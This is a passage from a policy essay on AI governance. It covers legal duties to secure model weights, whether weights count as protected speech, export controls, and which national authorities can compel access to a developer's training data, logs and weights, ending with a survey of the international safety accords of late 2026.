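Export licences don't prevent theft, so some laws require developers to secure their weights. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against the theft of weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

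Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights from theft, but perhaps not strong enough. If a criminal group stole a model that was good at finding software flaws, the developer would lose some sales, but hospitals and banks might lose much more. A legal duty can make the developer spend more on security than its own interests would justify.

The American rule of January 2025 shows how detailed a duty to protect weights could be. Approved data centres had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If somebody could copy the whole file through a connection within six months, the data centre could allow access only through a narrow, carefully checked API. A one-terabyte file, enough for 500 billion weights at two bytes each, takes six months to copy at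 about 63 kilobytes a second, and almost any ordinary network connection is faster than that.

The rule prohibited windows in the main server areas. It is easier to check compliance with requirements this precise than with a general duty to have safeguards, but precise requirements go out of date sooner and cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a licensing rule for weights could also violate the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to require permission before somebody publishes something. Courts have applied it to export controls on software. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written, but export rules restricted its publication. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held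 that source code was speech and that these restrictions were unconstitutional.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that judges should consider what the code does.

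Commentators disagree about whether this reasoning extends to weights. An article in Lawfare argues that it doesn't, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because of what they consist of and how people make them. If that is right, courts would apply strict scrutiny.

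The argument against protection seems somewhat stronger, but it can't rest only on people being unable to read weights, since they can't read a music file either. A better distinction is that a music file plays something a person composed, while a model produces answers that nobody wrote in advance.

The strength of a free-speech claim probably also depends on the type of transfer. A researcher who publishes weights for others to examine has a much stronger claim than a company that sends a secret file to a customer. The January 2025 rule largely avoided the free-speech question by exempting intentional publication, but a future rule that required a licence for open releases would raise it directly.

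In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts developed these protections in film censorship cases, requiring officials to decide quickly, obtain prompt review by a judge and justify any refusal. Vagle's position is sensible because, if courts later held that weights weren't speech, the government would have been slowed only a little, and in an emergency it could still issue a short temporary order. The June letter to Anthropic, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", would have been hard to defend under such a system.

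### Weights that are already public

Export controls can't recall weights after publication. Meta released the code for its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights a week later. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Ostrowski, 2024) describes how open-source developers then replicated the model and built new applications from it. Italy's order against DeepSeek didn't affect the copies of R1 people had already downloaded, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't reach them either, because a developer can't suspend a model on other people's machines.

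A control on open weights has to apply before release, when a government knows least about how people will use the model. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended that the government monitor open models and compare the evidence with set thresholds to decide when the risks justify a different policy. This avoids restricting harmless models on a guess. But if the evidence of danger comes from a model that is already public, the government can restrict only later models.

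### Whether export controls deepen concentration

Critics of export controls argue that the controls strengthen the companies and countries that are already ahead. They can point to the rule of November 2026, under which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A Brazilian cloud company may have to wait for a licence while an American rival builds a data centre in the same city. Brazilian developers would then be more likely to rent from American companies, which already own most of the world's AI chips.

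BIS justifies the restrictions by saying there is a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. BIS may be right, but the restrictions still burden local companies.

The argument is much weaker for controls on weights. They can't have caused today's concentration, because BIS never enforced the 2025 rule and the June letter lasted only 18 days. Developers of closed models also keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a licence requirement would seldom change what they do, and would mainly affect where they could put their servers and whom they could hire. Rozenshtein warns that restricting foreign employees' access to weights would make it very difficult for American laboratories to keep the foreign talent they rely on.

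Controls can push customers away from the leading companies. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to prefer an open-weight model it can run itself, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The effect on concentration may therefore depend most on how China treats new open releases, which China Daily reports could qualify for automatic licences. If Chinese officials approve these releases as a formality, little will change, but if they begin to refuse, developers elsewhere will lose their main source of near-frontier weights.

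## Which authority can reach which records

A single developer can be subject to American subpoenas, European regulators and the police of the country that hosts its servers, and each can reach only some of the developer's records. Two hypothetical cases show which authorities can reach the raw training data, the licences under which the developer obtained it, the training logs and the weights.

### A Californian company with servers abroad

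The first hypothetical company has its headquarters, staff and money in San Francisco. It keeps its licences at headquarters and its raw data in Ireland, in storage rented from an American cloud company. It trains its model on chips rented from an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi, and the training logs and finished weights are still on those machines. It sells access to the model in the EU and India but owns nothing in either place.

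| Record | Who could demand it | Legal basis | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in Ireland | US Federal Trade Commission, from the developer | Consumer protection law | EU limits on disclosing personal data |
| Raw data in Ireland | US prosecutors, from the cloud company | CLOUD Act | Too little evidence of a crime, or encryption |
| Raw data in Ireland | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | The power mainly covers personal data |
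| Licences in California | Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection law | Very little, if they are relevant |
| Licences in California | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 91 | The developer refuses and leaves the EU market |
| Training logs in Abu Dhabi | Federal Trade Commission or AI Office, from the developer | As above | The developer has deleted them |
| Training logs in Abu Dhabi | Emirati prosecutors | Emirati criminal law | Encryption, or American pressure |
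| Weights in Abu Dhabi | AI Office | AI Act, Article 92 | The developer may only have to give access, not a copy |
| Weights in Abu Dhabi | Emirati prosecutors | Emirati criminal law | Encryption, or American pressure |
| Any of the four | Indian courts or government | Copyright or data protection law | The developer has no assets in India |

American authorities can ask for the most records. A subpoena, which is an order to produce documents or testimony, covers documents in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are. The company controls the files in Ireland and Abu Dhabi because its engineers can log in to the machines there, so one American subpoena could cover all four kinds of record.

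In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the spokesperson didn't name them.

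None of these accounts mentions training data, but the FTC has asked about it before. In a 2023 demand to OpenAI, which the Washington Post published, the agency asked where the company had obtained its training data and how it had vetted the sources. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC also required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models that the company had built with users' pictures.

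The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which limits what it can do with this power. It would have a good case against a developer that broke a promise not to train on customers' conversations, but a much weaker one against a developer accused of copying a novelist's book. The FTC also can't punish a company for ignoring a demand without first asking a federal court to enforce it, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad.

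### European data and American orders

The Californian company could object that Article 48 of the GDPR stops it from handing over the raw data. Under this article, a foreign court's or agency's order to disclose personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, usually a mutual legal assistance treaty. States use these treaties to collect evidence for each other, mostly in criminal cases, so one would probably not help in an FTC investigation, which is civil. The GDPR allows transfers on some other grounds, but they are narrow.

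Article 48 of the GDPR covers only personal data. It would apply to much of a web crawl, hardly at all to a list of crawled domains, and to model weights only if they contain personal data. The EU's Data Act adds some protection for non-personal data by requiring cloud companies to guard against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

American judges can order a company to produce records even when a foreign law forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against giving evidence to foreigners did not stop American courts from ordering a French company to do so. Judges weigh factors including how important and specific the request is, whether there is another way to get the information, and what each country has at stake. A developer that is ordered to break European law this way has to choose between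 a penalty for contempt of court in America and a fine in Europe. It would probably try to avoid the choice by offering the FTC a search of the data, or a copy without the personal details.

The Stored Communications Act creates a similar barrier in American law. It generally forbids American providers from giving the contents of users' communications to a foreign government. If the Indian police wanted a customer's chats with an American company's model, they would usually have to send a treaty request to Washington.

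### What the CLOUD Act adds

Criminal investigators can also reach the data in Ireland through the American cloud company that stores it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft had spent more than four years resisting a warrant for emails on its servers in Dublin.

People sometimes describe the Act as giving the American government access to everything on an American cloud, but it has several limits:

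- To get the contents of stored files, investigators generally need a judge to issue a warrant based on evidence of a crime. The FTC can't get one for a civil case.
- The Act applies only to providers under American jurisdiction, so it doesn't reach the Emirati company in Abu Dhabi unless that company also does enough business in the United States.
- It doesn't oblige a provider to break encryption. If only the developer has the keys, the cloud company can hand over nothing but scrambled files.

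US Justice Department guidance from 2017 also advises prosecutors to approach a business directly rather than its cloud company, unless doing so would endanger the investigation. The Act therefore matters most when prosecutors suspect that the developer would destroy evidence.

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel a warrant that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the customer isn't American and the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the UK and Australia do. This wouldn't help here because the customer is a Californian company.

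### The countries where the machines are

Unlike American or Indian officials, officers of Ireland's Data Protection Commission can enter business premises in Ireland, inspect equipment and copy records. They can look for personal data used unlawfully, but they have no general power to check whether a developer paid for the books it trained on.

The only complete set of training logs and weights is in the United Arab Emirates. If Emirati prosecutors suspected a crime under their country's law, they could seize the machines that hold these records without asking anyone in San Francisco. The Emirati authorities have this power even though they didn't make the rules for the company's main markets and few of its customers live in the UAE.

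Encryption would protect files on a disk if the keys were kept in California. It protects weights less well while the model is running, because the chips have to calculate with the decrypted numbers. Newer chips can also encrypt their working memory, but that protection isn't fully reliable. The better safeguard may be political, because the United Arab Emirates needs American export licences for advanced chips and would risk losing them if it seized an American company's weights.

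A host country can also give up some of its powers by treaty. Under a treaty with Estonia, Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter a data centre that holds backups of Estonian government records. A private developer could ask for similar protection, but a host government would have much less reason to grant it.

India has no machines to seize. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India, and lets the government call for information. But most of the duties begin only in May 2027, and the Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, which probably exempts much of any web crawl. India's main leverage is its power to block a service. In 2020 it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and a developer with many paying Indian customers would have to take a similar threat seriously.

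### A Chinese company that gives its weights away

The second hypothetical company has its staff, money, data and machines in China, and has no office or assets in Europe. It publishes its weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them for free.

| Record | Who could demand it | Legal basis | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Chinese regulators | 2023 rules on generative AI | Very little, if the company offers a chatbot in China |
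| Raw data | European data protection authorities | GDPR, if it applies | China's Data Security Law, and no assets to seize |
| Licences | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 91 | The same |
| Training logs | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 91 | The same |
| Training logs | American agencies | Subpoena | The company may be outside American jurisdiction |
| Weights | Anyone | None needed | Nothing, once they are public |

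Chinese regulators have the clearest power over the records. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data when regulators ask, and provide technical help. The measures don't cover models offered only abroad, but China has many other ways to make a company in China cooperate.

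Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would restrict European authorities' access to records stored in China. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million in serious cases, and can lose its business licence. The Chinese term for law enforcement bodies probably also covers regulators that can impose fines, such as the AI Office.

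Article 36 gives Beijing a veto over the company's cooperation. The company could apply for approval if it wanted to cooperate, or cite the law as an excuse if it didn't. The article concerns data stored in China, so it wouldn't cover training logs that the company kept in Malaysia. It also seems to leave the company free to publish a general description of its data. DeepSeek has published an EU training-content summary, though it isn't very good.

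Even without Article 36, the AI Office might find less to request than in the first case. The AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from preparing technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office could still ask about copyright policy, but the company might have no suitable document to send.

If the company ignored the request, the Commission could fine it but would probably collect nothing, because Chinese courts are unlikely to help. The Commission could also ask Hugging Face to remove the download page, but that would inconvenience Europeans without giving the Commission the training logs.

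### Authority, leverage and physical control

An authority may have the legal right to demand a record, the leverage to penalize a refusal, or possession of the machine that holds the record, and having one does not guarantee the others. In the Californian case, these powers are spread across three jurisdictions. The EU has legal authority over the logs and some leverage, because the company wants European customers. The United Arab Emirates has the logs themselves. The United States has legal authority and the most leverage, because the company's executives live there and its money is in American banks.

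In the Chinese case, China has all three for everything except the weights, which it can no longer take back. The EU has little more than legal authority there, so its law is much stronger against the Californian company, even though the maximum fine is the same.

Courts can sometimes overcome a blocking law when they have leverage over whoever holds the records. In 2019 American courts held three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to produce records from China about suspected evasion of sanctions on North Korea, and set fines of $50,000 a day. The banks had argued that Chinese law forbade disclosure, but they needed access to the American financial system. A company that gives away weights in Europe and earns its money in China depends less on Europe, so European authorities have less leverage over it.

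This could change if the company grew, because it might then want to sell access to European businesses or raise money from foreign investors. MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. No foreign regulator had forced them to, but they valued the listing more than keeping the figures secret.

Physical control is also limited because files are easy to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry from Abu Dhabi to California in about 27 minutes. In 2013 a White House review group found that the United States took an average of ten months to answer foreign requests for evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties. An authority that expects a company to resist should therefore first order it to preserve its records. This places little burden on an honest developer, and in many countries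 it makes later deletion an offence in itself.

### Proposals for joint inspection

Authorities that want the same records could inspect them together or rely on each other's work. People have proposed four main ways to do this, and the two cases are a reasonable test of each.

**Shared auditors.** A private auditor could inspect the records once and report to several regulators. Medical device makers can already use one audit by a recognised firm to satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A similar system would suit the Californian company, which could let one firm examine the data in Ireland and the logs in Abu Dhabi instead of answering three governments separately, but the Chinese company would have no reason to hire such a firm. The auditor would need access to all three sites, and regulators would have to approve it, because an auditor that a developer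 chooses and pays has an obvious reason to be lenient.

**Inspection in a secure room.** To protect trade secrets, regulators could search the data on a secured computer, as experts did in the American copyright cases against OpenAI. But an FTC expert who read personal data in a Dublin office could still cause a breach of Article 48, which covers disclosure as well as transfer. It might be better for the Irish regulator to run the FTC's searches and send back only the answers, such as which of 500 domains appear in the crawl log. If the developer had published a cryptographic commitment to its dataset during training, the regulator could also check that it was searching the right files.

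An encouraging precedent is China's agreement to let America's audit regulator inspect the accounting firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. Chinese authorities had prevented full inspections for more than a decade, and in 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks examining audit records in Hong Kong. That December the regulator announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The inspectors worked in a place both governments could accept, and some personal data was view-only. But China agreed because its companies wanted American investors. Without a similar incentive, the offer of a secure room probably wouldn't persuade the second company or its government.

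**Recognising another state's findings.** The EU and the United States agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, which they could do because their rules for a clean factory were similar. Countries don't agree on what counts as lawful training data, so an American finding that the Californian company complied would be of little use in Germany or Japan. A finding of fact would be more useful abroad. If an Irish inspector certified that a list of crawled domains was complete, other authorities could accept the list and apply their own law to it. This seems the most practical of the four proposals, since it needs no new institution and only moderate trust between regulators.

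The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share some evidence with foreign counterparts that are investigating practices similar to those the FTC polices. This probably covers a regulator investigating a misleading privacy promise, but not one investigating a copyright complaint.

**An international body** would need the consent of the states that hold the records, including China. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in many countries. They can weigh uranium, seal its container and notice later if some is missing. Copying a set of weights leaves the original unchanged, so counting and sealing would reveal much less. An international body could still set a common format for records and train inspectors from countries that can't afford to train their own. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk describes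 an open letter asking the EU to support it. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but can't order anyone to disclose a bank's records.

### Whether provenance needs an international regime

International cooperation takes a lot of effort, which governments may do better to put into parts of AI policy other than data provenance. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compared nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, companies can escape rules by moving, some states lack the capacity to govern alone, and national systems need to work together. It found strong benefits from international work on overseeing providers of computing power, testing models, monitoring incidents and managing risks, but lower or mixed benefits for data provenance. CFG, a European think tank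 that summarised the paper, concluded that governments should handle areas with lower or mixed benefits nationally or with less international involvement.

Part of the reason is easy to see from the Californian case. A large market can require a training summary by itself, and a developer that has written one for Europe can publish it everywhere. The harm from a missing record is also usually smaller and slower than the harm from a dangerous model, which might affect many countries within days. (Dennis and colleagues did find strong benefits for *content* provenance, but that is about tracing what people see online, including AI output, not what a model learned from.)

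I-CONnect's *Governing A.I. Across Borders* argues that different national standards for provenance let companies choose the most permissive country, whose rules then in effect become the world's standard. The article proposes using existing institutions, for example by adding training-data standards to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It acknowledges that the agreement doesn't currently cover services, which probably leaves out AI systems.

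Companies that want to sell in Europe can't avoid the EU summary by moving training to Japan, so the fear of a race to the most permissive country seems somewhat overstated for them. That fear is well founded for copyright, because the place of training often determines whether an author can sue. The World Trade Organization decides by consensus among more than 160 members, so expanding this agreement could take many years.

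Dennis and colleagues are probably right that a full international regime for data records isn't worth setting up at present, but their result is a less convincing argument against cooperating on access. The AI Office can write its own form for a training summary, but it can't inspect a machine in Abu Dhabi without help. A few agreements between the countries that host most of the data centres would deal with much of this problem.

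### The accords and calls of late 2026

Governments and developers made several joint commitments or proposals in the last months of 2026. All of them concern safety more than provenance.

| | Who has agreed | Outside checks | Training-data records | Access for foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | External auditor of safety controls | Not covered | Not covered |
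| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Not covered | Shared findings and incident alerts |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Independent experts check risk management | Not specified | Not specified |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Nobody yet | Independent oversight | Not specified | Not specified |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and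 to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Accord could still give an outside auditor some access to training logs, because its controls cover training as well as deployment, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a control worked during training without a record of the run. But the auditor reports to the company's board and has no reason under the Accord to check where the data came from. Although the audit is voluntary and American, the EU's AI Office could ask the developer for the report under the AI Act and may find it useful.

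The Paris Call, signed on 9 November, has a wider group of signatories and weaker promises. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes promises by developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. This is a modest form of recognising another state's findings, but it covers tests of finished models, not the records behind them.

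The Call also offers whistleblowers confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks. An engineer could probably use them to report that a developer had hidden dangerous biological data from an auditor, but probably not to report a folder of pirated novels. A more basic weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacked teeth.

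Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is less detailed so far. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four principles during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under two of them, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify what the experts could inspect or what would happen if a developer refused. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there could matter much more than the Paris Call but will also be harder to reach.

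In a speech on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). "Independent oversight" could mean an inspectorate or a panel that writes an annual report, and a year is very little time to negotiate an inspectorate.

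If negotiators want to add a provenance rule, a duty to keep records would be the easiest place to start. Developers would have to preserve their crawl logs, licences and training logs for a fixed period and tell regulators which country the records are in. China could accept such a rule without letting in foreign inspectors, and the Californian company already has most of the files. Authorities would still have to argue about who may see the records, but the records would be there.
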